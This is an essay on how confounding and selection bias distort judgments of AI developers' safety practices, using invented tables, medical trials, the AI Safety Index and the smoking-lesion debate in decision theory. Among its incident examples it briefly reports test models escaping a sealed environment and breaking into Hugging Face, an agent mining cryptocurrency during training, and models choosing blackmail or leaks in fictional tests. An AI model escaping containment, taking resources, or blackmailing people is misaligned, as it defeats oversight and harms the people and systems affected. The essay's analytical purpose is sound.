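# Smoking-lesion confounding: judging AI safety practices by the developers who adopt them

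## How careful developers can make a useless practice look effective

AI developers decide for themselves much of what they do about safety. Some publish a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangers the company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Some have outsiders test a model before release, or adopt a training method that should make their models more honest. A safety practice is anything a developer chooses to do to make its AI systems safer. Whether a practice works matters both to legislatures considering requiring it and to companies considering copying it.

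If the developers that use a practice, its adopters, have fewer serious incidents than those that do not, the practice may be the reason, but the adopters might have had fewer incidents without it too. Adoption is voluntary, and a company that volunteers for safety work probably differs in other ways from one that does not. Its leaders may be more cautious and its staff more experienced, and it may have more money or a culture that lets an engineer delay a launch. In this section, "carefulness" means everything about a developer that lowers its risk, apart from the practice in question.

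The smoking lesion, a thought experiment philosophers use to test rival theories of rational choice, has the same structure. In its usual form, a genetic lesion inclines people to smoke and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. Smokers therefore get cancer more often than other people, but no smoker would lower the risk by quitting. Sjölander (2026) points out in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* that statisticians would call this confounding. For AI developers, carefulness corresponds to the lesion, adopting the practice to smoking, and a serious incident to cancer. The difference is that carefulness lowers the risk instead of raising it.

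### One hundred developers

Imagine 100 AI developers, of which 40 are careful and 60 are not. In any year a careful developer has a 10% chance of a serious incident and a careless one has a 40% chance. Careful developers adopt a certain practice with probability 0.9, careless ones with probability 0.2. The practice does nothing at all. On average, the numbers come out like this:

| | Adopters | Their expected incidents | Non-adopters | Their expected incidents |
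|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 36 | 3.6 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Careless | 12 | 4.8 | 48 | 19.2 |
| All | 48 | 8.4 (17.5%) | 52 | 19.6 (37.7%) |

Careful developers have a 10% risk of an incident with or without the practice, and careless developers have a 40% risk either way. Someone who saw only the bottom row would conclude that the practice cuts the risk by more than half. The gap arises entirely because 36 of the 48 adopters are careful, compared with 4 of the 52 non-adopters. A larger sample would only make a statistician more confident in the wrong conclusion, because with 10,000 developers in the same proportions, the rates would still be 17.5% for adopters and 37.7% for non-adopters.

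Three arrows are enough to draw the situation:

- carefulness → adoption
- carefulness → incidents
- adoption → incidents

Sjölander draws the same three arrows between lesion, smoking and cancer, and includes the one from smoking to cancer to allow for the possibility that smoking does some harm. For a safety practice, the disputed arrow is the one from adoption to incidents. In the population above, adoption has no effect on incidents. Carefulness is a confounder, a common cause of adoption and incidents, so the two correlate even if neither affects the other.

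The difference in incident rates between adopters and non-adopters can therefore have two components. The selection effect is the part due to who adopts, and the treatment effect is the part the practice itself produces. Separating them requires knowing what incident rate the adopters would have had without the practice. Here that rate is 17.5%, the same as with it, so the treatment effect is zero and the whole gap of 20.2 percentage points is due to selection. Medical researchers call one common form of this problem healthy user bias. *How Do You Know Which Health Care Effectiveness Research You Can Trust?*, a guide to study design, describes it as the mistake of crediting a treatment with the good health of people who look after themselves and would have done better than others anyway.

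### Observing and intervening

P(I | A), the chance of an incident among the developers that in fact adopt, is easy to confuse with P(I | do(A)), the chance of an incident if someone made every developer adopt. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016) explain the difference in *The Effects of Interventions*, a chapter of a statistics textbook. An analyst who conditions on a variable only selects the cases where it has a certain value, whereas one who intervenes sets the value and may change other things as a result. On the diagram, we represent an intervention by erasing every arrow that leads into the variable. If a law makes all 100 developers adopt, carefulness no longer influences who adopts, so we erase the arrow from carefulness to adoption and keep the other two.

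Two quantities survive the erasure. The mix of careful and careless developers stays as it was, because the law acts on adoption and leaves carefulness alone. And a developer of either type responds to the practice in the same way whether it chose the practice or had to accept it. With c standing for the type of developer, careful or careless, the two probabilities are then

P(I | A) = sum over c of P(I | A, c) P(c | A)

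P(I | do(A)) = sum over c of P(I | A, c) P(c)

The second line, the adjustment formula, differs from the first only in its weights. P(I | A) weights each type by its share among the adopters, who are 75% careful: 0.75 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.175. P(I | do(A)) weights each type by its share among all developers, who are 40% careful: 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.28. If nobody could adopt the practice, the result would also be 0.28, because the practice doesn't change either type's risk. A legislature that used the adopters' 17.5% rate to predict the effect of a mandate would expect 17.5 incidents a year among the 100 developers, but there would still be 28, as there were before the mandate.

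Pearl, Glymour and Jewell add the condition that the intervention must have no side effects. A patient forced to take a drug despite religious objections may fare differently from one who simply receives it. Similarly, a developer that adopts a practice because the law requires it might do the minimum, and the incident rate under the mandate would then differ from the one in the formula.

The formula also requires data that an analyst may not have, including which developers are careful. Bulbulia (2024), in *Methods in causal inference. Part 1*, a tutorial for researchers in the human sciences, states more generally that once the analyst has adjusted for the measured traits, no other trait may influence both adoption and outcome. He adds that without random assignment, researchers can seldom be sure of this. Each type of developer must also include both adopters and non-adopters. The example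 barely meets this requirement, because it has only four careful non-adopters. In about two years out of three, none of the four would have an incident, so an estimate of their risk from a single year's data would usually be zero. If all 40 careful developers had adopted, there would be no careful non-adopters to compare them with.

Even a complete table is not enough to tell whether the practice works. Suppose that adopting the practice makes developers careful, rather than the other way around. The table could look exactly the same, but a mandate would now make three-quarters of all developers careful, and the incident rate would fall to 17.5%. Adjusting for carefulness would then be a mistake, because it would remove the effect that the practice has through carefulness. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell make the same point with a drug that acts by changing patients' blood pressure. The right comparison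 there is between takers and non-takers, without adjusting for blood pressure.

The two stories differ in their assumptions about what causes what, and tabulating the data can't show which assumption is right. In *Causal inference in statistics*, Pearl (2009) states the general principle that every causal conclusion from observational data depends on some causal assumption that the same data cannot test. It follows, he says, that statistical methods alone can neither detect nor correct confounding. Often the assumption is easy to defend. If a developer had its cautious leadership and experienced staff years before the practice existed, the practice did not produce them. But someone has to check the developer's history to establish this.

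### When the practice does work

Confounding can also exaggerate the effect of a practice that works. Suppose the practice now cuts every developer's risk by a quarter, from 10% to 7.5% for the careful and from 40% to 30% for the careless, and nothing else changes. The 48 adopters then have 36 × 0.075 + 12 × 0.30 = 6.3 expected incidents, a rate of 13.1%, while the non-adopters' rate remains 37.7%. The practice appears to cut risk by 65%, but the true reduction is 25%. The adjustment formula gives the correct reduction, with a risk of 0.4 × 0.075 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 21% if every developer adopts and 28% if none does.

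The gap between the groups is now 24.6 percentage points. Without the practice, the adopters' rate would have been 17.5%, so 4.4 of those points are treatment effect. The other 20.2 are selection, the same as before.

The 4.4-point reduction is the practice's effect on the developers that adopted it. Across all 100 developers the effect is larger, 7 points, because the holdouts are mostly careless and have more risk to remove. Bulbulia calls the first quantity the "average treatment effect in the treated" and the second the "average treatment effect". The distinction matters for policy because the practice now prevents 2.1 incidents a year among the 48 adopters, while a mandate would prevent a further 4.9 among the 52 holdouts. The holdouts would therefore gain more than the adopters do, but far less than the raw comparison suggests. A reader who expected their rate to drop from 37.7% to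 13.1% would predict almost 13 fewer incidents a year.

Selection can also hide harm. If the practice raised every developer's risk by a quarter, to 12.5% and 50%, the adopters would have a rate of 21.9% and would still look much safer than the non-adopters. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell give a medical example of the reverse, with 700 patients, in which a helpful drug looks harmful in the pooled data. Among men, 93% of those who take the drug recover, against 87% of those who do not. Among women, the figures are 73% and 69%. In the pooled data, those who take the drug recover less often than those who do not, because most of them are women, and women recover less often with or without it. Weighting each sex's recovery rates by its share of the whole population gives an estimated recovery rate of 83.2% if everyone took the drug and 78.2% if nobody did.

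Careless developers could also be the more likely adopters, for example if customers or regulators pressed a practice mainly on companies with a bad record. Doctors often create a similar pattern by steering a treatment towards patients at particular risk, which *Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked*, a guide for researchers who study the effects of medicines in use, lists as channeling bias. If the practice cuts risk by a quarter, as before, but careless developers adopt it with probability 0.9 and careful ones with probability 0.2, adopters have an incident rate of 27.1% and non-adopters 14.7%. The practice makes every developer safer, but it would appear to nearly double the risk. To guess the direction of the error, an analyst has to know something about why developers adopt the practice.

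### Two cases from medicine

The 100 developers are invented, but selection this strong has occurred in medicine. In one famous case, the "practice" was taking a placebo, so there was no doubt that it was useless.

The Coronary Drug Project, a large trial that began in the 1960s, tested drugs to change the blood fats of men who had survived a heart attack. Curt Furberg describes the results in the James Lind Library's *Two main ways to analyze clinical trial data*. Over five years, 18.2% of the men on a drug called clofibrate died, against 19.4% of those on placebo, a difference that chance could easily explain. Among the men on clofibrate, 15.0% of those who took at least 80% of their pills died, against 24.6% of those who took fewer. This gap is not good evidence that clofibrate helped the men who took it, because the placebo group had a similar gap, with deaths of 15.1% among men who took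 their pills faithfully and 28.2% among those who did not. In a later trial of aspirin after heart attacks, the gap among placebo patients was even wider, at 5.1% against 22.0%.

The reasons these men kept taking their pills, or stopped, were related to their chances of survival. Men who took their pills reliably may also have lived more healthily in general, or men who fell seriously ill may have stopped taking their pills and then died of the illness. The original investigators adjusted for 40 characteristics recorded when the men joined, and the gap barely changed. For decades afterwards, researchers cited the result as proof that adjustment cannot correct for this kind of difference.

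That conclusion was too strong. Murray and Hernán (2018), in *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, re-analyzed the placebo group with newer methods, using what the trial's doctors had recorded about each man at the start and at his visits over the five years. A first re-analysis had cut the difference between good and poor adherers from 10.9 percentage points to 2.5, with a range from −2.1 to 7.0. The 2018 estimates ranged from −0.7 to 4.5 points depending on the model, and the main estimate was almost exactly zero. Their margins of error are wide, more than 12 points on either side for the main estimate, so the first re-analysis is probably the better evidence. Still, most of the gap disappeared once the analysts had repeated measurements of the right traits. But nobody studying a real safety practice will know the right answer beforehand, as these analysts did. A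 placebo should not affect whether a man lives or dies, so they could judge their adjustment by how close the result came to zero.

The other case concerns workplace wellness programmes, which employers in the United States buy in the hope of healthier staff and lower medical bills. *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?* (Jones, Molitor and Reif, 2019) measured selection and treatment separately among 4,834 employees of the University of Illinois. The researchers offered 3,300 of them, picked at random, a programme of health screening, a questionnaire about habits, and classes; the other 1,534 could not take part. Among those offered the programme, the employees who went on to complete its first step were already spending $1,384 a year less on health care than the rest in the year or so before it began. After it began, participants spent $1,658 a year less than non-participants. An employer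 who looked only at the second figure would have thought the programme was very good value.

In the first year, employees randomly chosen to receive the offer had medical spending about $11 a month higher than those who were not, a difference indistinguishable from zero. Jones and colleagues still found no significant effect on spending after 30 months. Their estimates for medical spending and absence from work were precise enough to rule out 84% of the effects that 112 earlier studies had reported. Most of the earlier research on such programmes had compared people who chose to take part with people who did not.

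Selection in Illinois was mixed, however. Future participants were more likely to have run in local races and went to the campus gym more often, but they had also taken somewhat more sick leave and were less likely to work over 50 hours a week. "Carefulness" in a developer is presumably just as mixed, and a trait that lowers the risk of one sort of incident may do nothing about another. Adjustment also worked less well in Illinois than in the Coronary Drug Project. When Jones and colleagues compared participants with non-participants and controlled for a long list of other characteristics, the programme still looked better for people's health than it did in the randomised comparison.

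## What the public record on AI developers shows

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the closest real-world counterpart to the table of 100 invented developers. The institute is a nonprofit that has long campaigned for stronger action against catastrophic risks from AI. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on nine companies for 37 indicators, and seven outside experts used that evidence to assign letter grades in six domains.

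Two of the domains roughly correspond to practice and outcome. Safety Frameworks grades the companies' published frameworks, and Current Harms, according to the institute, covers "demonstrated safety outcomes rather than commitments or processes". The table gives both grades, along with each company's average on HELM Safety, a Stanford set of five tests that score a model between 0 and 1, mostly for refusing harmful requests.

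| Developer | Public framework | Safety Frameworks | Current Harms | HELM Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | yes | B− | B− | 0.96 |
| OpenAI | yes | C+ | C | 0.97 |
| Google DeepMind | yes | C | C | 0.87 |
| Meta | yes | C− | D− | no score |
| xAI | yes | D | F | 0.87 |
| Z.ai | no | D− | C− | 0.81 |
| Alibaba Cloud | no | D− | C− | 0.98 |
| DeepSeek | no | F | D− | 0.80 |
| Mistral | no | F | F | 0.67 |

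Companies with better grades for their frameworks tend to have better grades for harms. The index converts letter grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. On that scale, the two sets of grades have a correlation of 0.70, where 1 would be a perfect straight line and 0 no linear relation. The institute does not publish this figure, which was calculated for this report from the letter grades, as were all the correlations with the index's grades below.

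With only nine companies, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from 0.06 to 0.93, so the true relation could be anything from negligible to almost perfect. Without Anthropic, the correlation falls to 0.56 and the interval includes zero. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) had the same problem in *Safety, or Just Capability?* when they compared AI models' general knowledge with their ability to recognise harmless behaviour as harmless. The correlation was 0.85 across their first nine models but 0.16 across 20.

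The relation is also weaker when companies are compared only by whether they have a framework, not by how good it is. The five companies with a framework average 1.48 grade points for Current Harms, compared with 1.03 for the four without one. One company with a framework received the best grade, but another received one of the two Fs.

### The companies that do not fit

Meta has a middling framework and a poor grade for harms. It had no scores on any of the index's benchmarks, so the reviewers judged it on other evidence. One reviewer cited a New Mexico jury's finding that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangered children, which cost the company $375 million. The evidence also included a claim in court filings, which Meta disputes, that its chief executive approved romantic chatbot companions for minors. Meta's framework covers cyberattacks, chemical and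 biological weapons, and loss of control over AI, so even full compliance with it would do little to stop chatbots from flirting with teenagers.

Other frameworks have the same gap. OpenAI's defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. One of Anthropic's two frameworks has a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths from a single incident or a billion dollars in losses. Most of the events that lowered the Current Harms grades were of another kind, such as suicides that families blame on chatbots, and xAI's Grok producing sexualised images of real people, including children. If companies with better frameworks have fewer harms like these, the frameworks are probably not the main reason. Writing a framework could still help indirectly, if it leads a company to hire people and set up tests that also catch smaller problems.

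Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, by contrast, have not published frameworks. They avoided an F in that domain only because they have safety teams and have signed general industry commitments. Yet both have a C− for harms, well above Meta and xAI. Alibaba has the highest HELM Safety score, and Z.ai has the highest score on AIR-Bench, a set of 5,694 prompts based on government rules and company policies. A company can evidently train a model to refuse harmful requests without publishing a framework. But Chinese rules require security assessments before release, so these two may follow procedures that resemble parts of a framework and that the grade doesn't reflect.

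### What else could produce the correlation

The most obvious alternative explanation is home country. In this index, all five developers with a framework belong to American companies, while the four without one are Chinese or French. Comparing adopters with non-adopters therefore means comparing American companies with foreign ones. An analyst cannot adjust for home country, because no country in the index has companies both with and without a framework.

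Money, staff and leadership are harder to observe. A rich company can pay both for lawyers to write a framework and for the engineers and computing time that make a model behave better. The Future of Life Institute concedes that its index's reliance on documents may undervalue safety culture, which is a large part of what "carefulness" means here. The index therefore hardly measures the trait that an analyst would most want to adjust for.

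Willingness to disclose could raise both of a company's grades, because publishing more gives the reviewers more to credit in every domain. The institute works mainly from public material and says it has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice. Five of the nine companies also answered its questionnaire, including the four with the best overall grades.

The harms grade goes along with the other domains about as closely as it does with frameworks, as it would if disclosure or general reputation were behind the correlation. Its correlation is 0.60 with Risk Assessment, 0.75 with Existential Safety, 0.77 with Governance and Accountability, and 0.79 with Information Sharing. That last domain covers practices like publishing a model's standing instructions, signing international statements and answering the institute's own questionnaire, which can hardly prevent many harms. With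 nine companies, the differences among these figures mean nothing. But frameworks have no special connection with outcomes in this index, and their grades are so similar to those for Information Sharing, with a correlation of 0.93, that nobody could separate the effects of the two.

The same panel graded both domains. Each reviewer received the evidence for all six domains, graded those within their expertise, and decided how much weight to give each indicator. A reviewer who has just read a company's impressive framework may judge its incidents more leniently. Outsiders cannot check for this because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. Axios's *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several panellists share serious concerns about advanced AI. It also quotes Mistral's objection that business customers can build their own safety controls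 into its models, which are free to download and modify.

The benchmark scores offer a partial check because the panel did not help produce them. The framework grades correlate at 0.71 with HELM Safety, 0.50 with AIR-Bench, 0.60 with TrustLLM and 0.82 with a group of tests from the Center for AI Safety. The panel's general impressions of a company therefore cannot explain everything. However, these figures leave out Meta, and they are fragile. Google's model scored zero on one of the five HELM tests, and its published average of 0.87 matches the average of the other four. Including the zero lowers its average to 0.70 and the correlation with HELM Safety from 0.71 to 0.46.

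Finally, Current Harms is only partly about harms. Four of its nine indicators are benchmarks or groups of benchmarks. Three others cover whether a company protects its safeguards against later tampering, whether it watermarks AI-generated content, and whether it trains on users' conversations by default. The eighth covers serious incidents and the company's response to them, and the ninth covers military work. Several of these indicators measure practices or policies, so the scoring itself will tend to make a company that adopts many practices do well in both domains. The watermarking indicator also reflects a company's home country, since the three Chinese developers get a "yes" because a national standard obliges them to label AI-generated content.

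### Safer models or just more capable ones?

The developers of the most capable models tend to have more money and more reason to write a safety framework. If capable models also score better on safety tests, capability is a confounder. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared safety benchmarks with general capability across dozens of models and found that scores on many of the benchmarks rose closely with both capability and the computing power used in training. On such a benchmark, a company could improve its safety score just by building a bigger model.

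More recent tests show a less uniform pattern. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured models' inclination towards dangerous actions in areas such as cybersecurity and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models and among those most inclined to act dangerously. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test based on human rights, compared models from the same developer. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm.

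Part of the disagreement comes from how a test is scored. Wang and colleagues tested how well models could classify records of AI agents' actions as safe or unsafe. A score that gave equal weight to missing unsafe records and flagging harmless ones had a correlation of 0.71 with the models' general knowledge. When they counted only how often a model correctly passed harmless records, the correlation was 0.16. The benchmark's official score has another flaw, because a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models. In fictional scenarios where a model could resort to blackmail or leak secrets, more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44.

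*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) looked for a common ability behind eight safety benchmarks, using results from 134 models. A single ability accounted for 47% of the variation, but the best statistical description used three, which together accounted for 77%. One of the three, strictness in refusing requests, was almost unrelated to another that included a test of truthfulness. An analyst would therefore have to check separately for each benchmark whether capability is a confounder, and in which direction.

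Capability probably isn't the main reason that framework grades and test results agree in the index. The grades agree best with the Center for AI Safety's tests, which the institute uses because they correlate little with general capability. Money, openness and home country could still explain the agreement. These benchmark studies all compare models with one another, though. A study relating the practices of many developers to their models' behaviour in tests would be more useful, but nobody seems to have published one.

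### Why incident counts can make a good practice look bad

Counts of real incidents have their own biases, as grades and tests do, and several of these biases make the developers that do the most about safety look worse.

Developers often adopt practices because something has gone wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models without their usual safeguards when they escaped from a sealed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August the company paused some training and announced stricter rules. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company paused training again in late September because another system had got onto the internet and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that by November the company was training its frontier models without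 live internet access, monitoring them in most settings and requiring a safety review before each new stage of use.

An analyst who compared developers at the end of 2026 would find that OpenAI had many safety practices and many known incidents. Most of the incidents came before the practices, so the comparison would suffer from channeling bias and would not show that the practices were useless or harmful. The index stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so none of this affected its grades.

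Recording the date of each adoption would help but not remove the problem. OpenAI says in Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the August measures were also a response to the growing capability of its models. More capable models can do more damage, so the risk may rise as a developer adopts new practices. A before-and-after comparison could then show no improvement even if the practices prevented a great deal of harm.

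Some practices follow incidents less closely. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, matched 1,901 AI incidents with the risk reports that companies listed in the United States must file for investors. In 1,049 cases the company had not previously disclosed that type of risk, and it did so by its next regular report in only 99 of them. This bias is therefore probably small for disclosure to investors, but it is likely to be much larger for security measures after a break-in.

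Developers that search harder for problems also find more of them. After the July break-in, OpenAI set AI agents to attack its own training systems, and they found weaknesses in almost every service that still gave models some access to the internet. If the company had not searched, it would have known of fewer problems and been less safe. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which builds an index of AI incidents for insurers, lists investment in detection as a source of bias in the figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish.

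The entries in the AI Safety Index show the same bias. One incident listed under Anthropic is a spying campaign that used its Claude model. Anthropic detected the campaign and made it public itself. An incident listed under Alibaba involved an AI agent that began mining cryptocurrency during training. The company's firewall caught it, and the researchers described it in a paper. A developer that didn't monitor its systems or publish what it found would have had a clean record in both cases. Such disclosure is rare. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies themselves report fewer than 2% of incidents.

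Most other incidents come to light through the press. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) warns that the AI Incident Database, a public collection based largely on news stories, is skewed towards surprising or controversial events. It adds that incident data in general usually reflect how people report incidents more than what happens.

The number of users also affects how many incidents are reported. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* classifies 1,600 incidents from that database. OpenAI is the developer named most often, in 14% of incidents, followed by Meta with 10%. OpenAI's count rose sharply in 2023, after it had launched ChatGPT to the public, and growth in users is a more plausible explanation than sudden carelessness. The MIT AI Risk Initiative also notes that the developer is unknown for almost half of all reported incidents, which makes any ranking of companies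 doubtful.

These influences multiply one another:

recorded incidents = uses × harms per use × share of harms that somebody records

A safety practice should lower the rate of harm per use. Big, well-known developers, which can also afford the most practices, are likely to have more users and a larger share of their harms recorded. If one developer has ten times as many users as another and half the rate of harm per use, it will still have five times as many recorded incidents, even if people record the same share of harms at both.

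Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, tried to separate the amount of use from the rate of harm in US chatbot conversations about suicide and self-harm. They estimated that chatbots encouraged such thoughts, or failed to discourage them, in 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Conversations in which people sought help on these subjects grew from about 4 million to 12 million, so the rate of bad responses fell from 60% to 33% while the total rose by two-thirds. These are rough estimates that apply OpenAI's figures to other chatbots, and the researchers' model gave only a 59% probability that harm per conversation had fallen while use grew.

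The incident database would not have been an adequate substitute. For the same question, an automated count of harms in its entries rose from 2 in 2024 to between 10,000 and 110,000 in 2025, mostly because two entries described whole groups of users or chatbots instead of single cases. Mengesha and colleagues add that databases built on news reports over-represent dramatic events covered in English. That alone may make Chinese developers look safer in them.

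There is no reason to expect these biases to be just large enough to cancel out the flattering effect of carefulness. In a comparison based on grades, carefulness and openness probably make practices look better than they are. The number of users and the effort put into detection could easily make the same practices look worse than they are if the comparison uses raw incident counts.

### Why no single practice can take the credit

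Developers tend to adopt several safety practices together, so even a perfect measure of harm would not show which practice had reduced it. The Future of Life Institute found that the five companies with a safety framework are also the only ones with bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws. (xAI's bounty covers ordinary security flaws but not the behaviour of its models.) Because the two practices occur at exactly the same companies, no statistical method can separate their effects within this group.

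Outside testing before release is almost as closely tied to having a framework. Four of the five companies with a framework report such tests, and none of the four without one does. Only xAI has a framework but reports no outside tests, so any estimate of what a framework achieves without them would depend on one company. xAI's F for harms is also due in large part to a scandal over its image generator.

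Following a single developer over time does not isolate the effect of one practice if the developer changes several at once. Within about four months of the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI cut off internet access during training, isolated its systems more thoroughly, extended its monitoring, and began to require safety cases, which are written arguments with evidence that a model is safe enough. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that it also gave four outside organisations access to its internal models and systems. If OpenAI's incidents become rarer in 2027, these changes together may be the reason, but nobody will be able to tell which of them another company should copy.

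OpenAI designed the package so that one layer can stop what another lets through. Suppose a sealed test environment stops 90% of a model's attempts to reach the internet, and monitoring independently stops 90% of whatever gets past it. Out of 100 attempts, all 100 succeed with neither safeguard, 10 with either one alone, and 1 with both. The safeguard a developer introduces first will therefore appear to prevent 90 escapes and the second only 9, although the two are equally effective.

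## The smoking lesion and the two ways to read the correlation

A developer often has to decide whether to adopt a safety practice before anyone has isolated the practice's effect. It may know that adopters have fewer incidents but believe that this is only because careful companies are the ones that adopt. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether such a correlation gives anyone a reason to act. Their standard example, the smoking lesion, began as a serious scientific hypothesis about cigarettes.

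### Fisher's gene

Around 1950, Austin Bradford Hill and Richard Doll compared about 1,500 lung cancer patients in English hospitals with a similar number of other patients. The cancer patients were more likely to smoke cigarettes, and to smoke heavily. Ronald Fisher, a geneticist who had also founded much of modern statistics, thought this was a good reason for more research but not proof that smoking causes cancer. *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics* (Fisher, 1958) lists three possible reasons for a correlation between A and B: A causes B, B causes A, or something else causes both. Assigning A at random rules out the last two, because neither B nor a common cause can then affect who gets A. But nobody could run that experiment on smoking, since it would mean forbidding a thousand teenagers to smoke and forcing another thousand to smoke thirty cigarettes a day.

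Fisher thought early cancer might cause smoking, because the disease begins with slight inflammation years before a doctor can diagnose it, and people in mild discomfort often reach for a cigarette. He considered a common cause of both more likely, and the obvious candidate was a person's genes. Inbred strains of mice almost always differ in how often they get cancer and which types they get. If smokers and non-smokers also differed genetically, he expected their cancer rates to differ whatever effect tobacco had.

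*Smoking. The Cancer Controversy* (Fisher, 1959) reprints the letters in which Fisher first proposed this idea, in August 1957, and then supported it with data on twins. Among German men, 51% of non-identical pairs had distinctly different smoking habits, compared with 24% of identical pairs. One critic suggested that identical twins copy each other more. Fisher replied with data on identical female twins. Smoking habits differed in four of the 27 pairs who had lived apart since birth or soon after, and in five of the 26 pairs who had grown up together.

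The twin data are evidence that genes influence smoking, but they did not cover cancer. Fisher had little more than the mice to support the other half of his hypothesis, that the same genes cause the disease. He was wrong, and smoking does cause lung cancer. *How can a top scientist be so confidently wrong?* (2022) recounts a 1991 article in which Paul Stolley criticised Fisher, himself a smoker, for being unwilling to examine all the evidence and for never organising a study to follow up his theory. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues had already replied in 1959 that such a gene would need an implausibly strong connection with smoking.

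Tobacco companies promoted the genetic explanation too. According to the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, they assumed that people who believed it would carry on smoking. In the smoking lesion problem, philosophers stipulate that the explanation is true and ask whether someone who believes it should carry on smoking.

### Newcomb's problem and its medical relatives

The question became important to philosophers because of a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb invented and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A player faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box alone or both. A predictor with a good record has already forecast the choice. If it expected the player to take only the opaque box, it put $1 million inside. Otherwise it left that box empty. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright,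 2008) works through the case with a predictor that is right 90% of the time. Players who take only the opaque box win $900,000 on average, and players who take both win $101,000. Yet when the player chooses, the million is already either in the box or not, so taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one.

In another case from Nozick's essay, Joe knows that his father was either Stu, who died of a hereditary disease, or Tom, who did not. The disease is inherited along with an inclination towards academic work. Joe would like to be an academic, but becoming an athlete would be evidence that he is Tom's son and will not get the disease. Nozick thought it would be wild to choose a career on that basis, since nothing Joe does can change who his father was.

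Joe faces what philosophers now call a medical Newcomb problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* defines these problems as cases where a medical condition and a behaviour correlate because they have a common cause, although neither causes the other. The person would enjoy the behaviour but would take it as a sign of the condition.

Gibbard and Harper (1976), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, developed a solution that the philosopher Robert Stalnaker had suggested in a letter four years earlier. They distinguished an act's value as news, which is how glad a well-wisher would be to hear that the agent had performed it, from its efficacy, which is how well it would bring about what the agent wants. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act that would be the best news. Causal decision theory (CDT), which Gibbard and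 Harper argued for, is the rule of choosing the act expected to bring about the best results.

Their best-known example, retold in *Does Evidential Decision Theory really fail Solomon's Problem?*, is about King Solomon, who wants to sleep with another man's wife. A lack of charisma often leads leaders both to have such affairs and to lose their thrones in revolts, but the affairs don't cause the revolts. If Solomon follows EDT, he abstains because an affair would be evidence that he lacks charisma, even though abstaining won't make him more charismatic.

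By the early 1980s the smoking case was a standard objection to EDT. *Rational Decision Theory* (1983), a doctoral dissertation, lists "Fisher's smoking gene problem" beside Newcomb's among the well-known counterexamples. Andy Egan's *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (2005) gives the usual modern version, in which Susan knows about the lesion and would rather smoke than not, whether or not she gets cancer. Egan thinks it is clear that she should smoke. Some writers avoid the tobacco example because smoking does cause cancer in real life. *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?* discusses a version about chewing gum and throat abscesses.

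Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion problem have almost the same payoffs. The blog post *Counterfactuals* compares a cigarette to the extra $1,000 and cancer to missing the million. In both problems, a small gain is correlated with a big loss that it does not cause.

Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion differ in how the hidden fact came about. Newcomb's predictor filled the box based on a forecast of the player's choice, and would probably have filled it differently if the player had been disposed to reason differently. No forecast caused the lesion, and a smoker who switches to another theory of rational choice still has the same genes. One can therefore consistently take one box in Newcomb's problem and smoke in the lesion problem. A developer's choice about a safety practice resembles the smoker's in this respect, since no forecast that the company would adopt the practice made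 its leaders and staff careful.

### The sums for a developer that does not know its type

Under both theories, an agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility, a sum of the values of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The two differ in which probabilities they use. With a for the act, o for the outcome, and u(a, o) for how good that outcome is after that act, the formulas are

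EDT: V(a) = sum over o of P(o | a) × u(a, o)

CDT: U(a) = sum over o of P(o | do(a)) × u(a, o)

Gibbard and Harper wrote the CDT formula using the probability that outcome o would happen if the agent took action a. In causal diagrams, do-notation serves much the same purpose.

Consider again the 100 developers and the useless practice. Suppose that an incident costs a developer 100 and the practice costs 5, in whatever units the company cares about. One developer does not know whether it is careful and regards itself as a typical member of the industry. Its sums are as follows:

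| Theory and act | Chance of an incident | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| EDT, adopt | 17.5% | −22.5 |
| EDT, decline | 37.7% | −37.7 |
| CDT, adopt | 28% | −33 |
| CDT, decline | 28% | −28 |

A developer that follows EDT adopts the practice and one that follows CDT declines, because they estimate their own type differently. Under EDT, the developer's probability that it is careful is 75% if it adopts and 8% if it declines, which are the shares of careful companies among adopters and decliners. Under CDT, it uses 40% in both cases, since adopting can't change what kind of company it is. In Egan's formulas, both theories sum over hypotheses about what depends on the agent's choice, but EDT weights each hypothesis by its probability given the act, and CDT by its probability before the act. With only two types of developer, the CDT sum is the adjustment formula with costs added.

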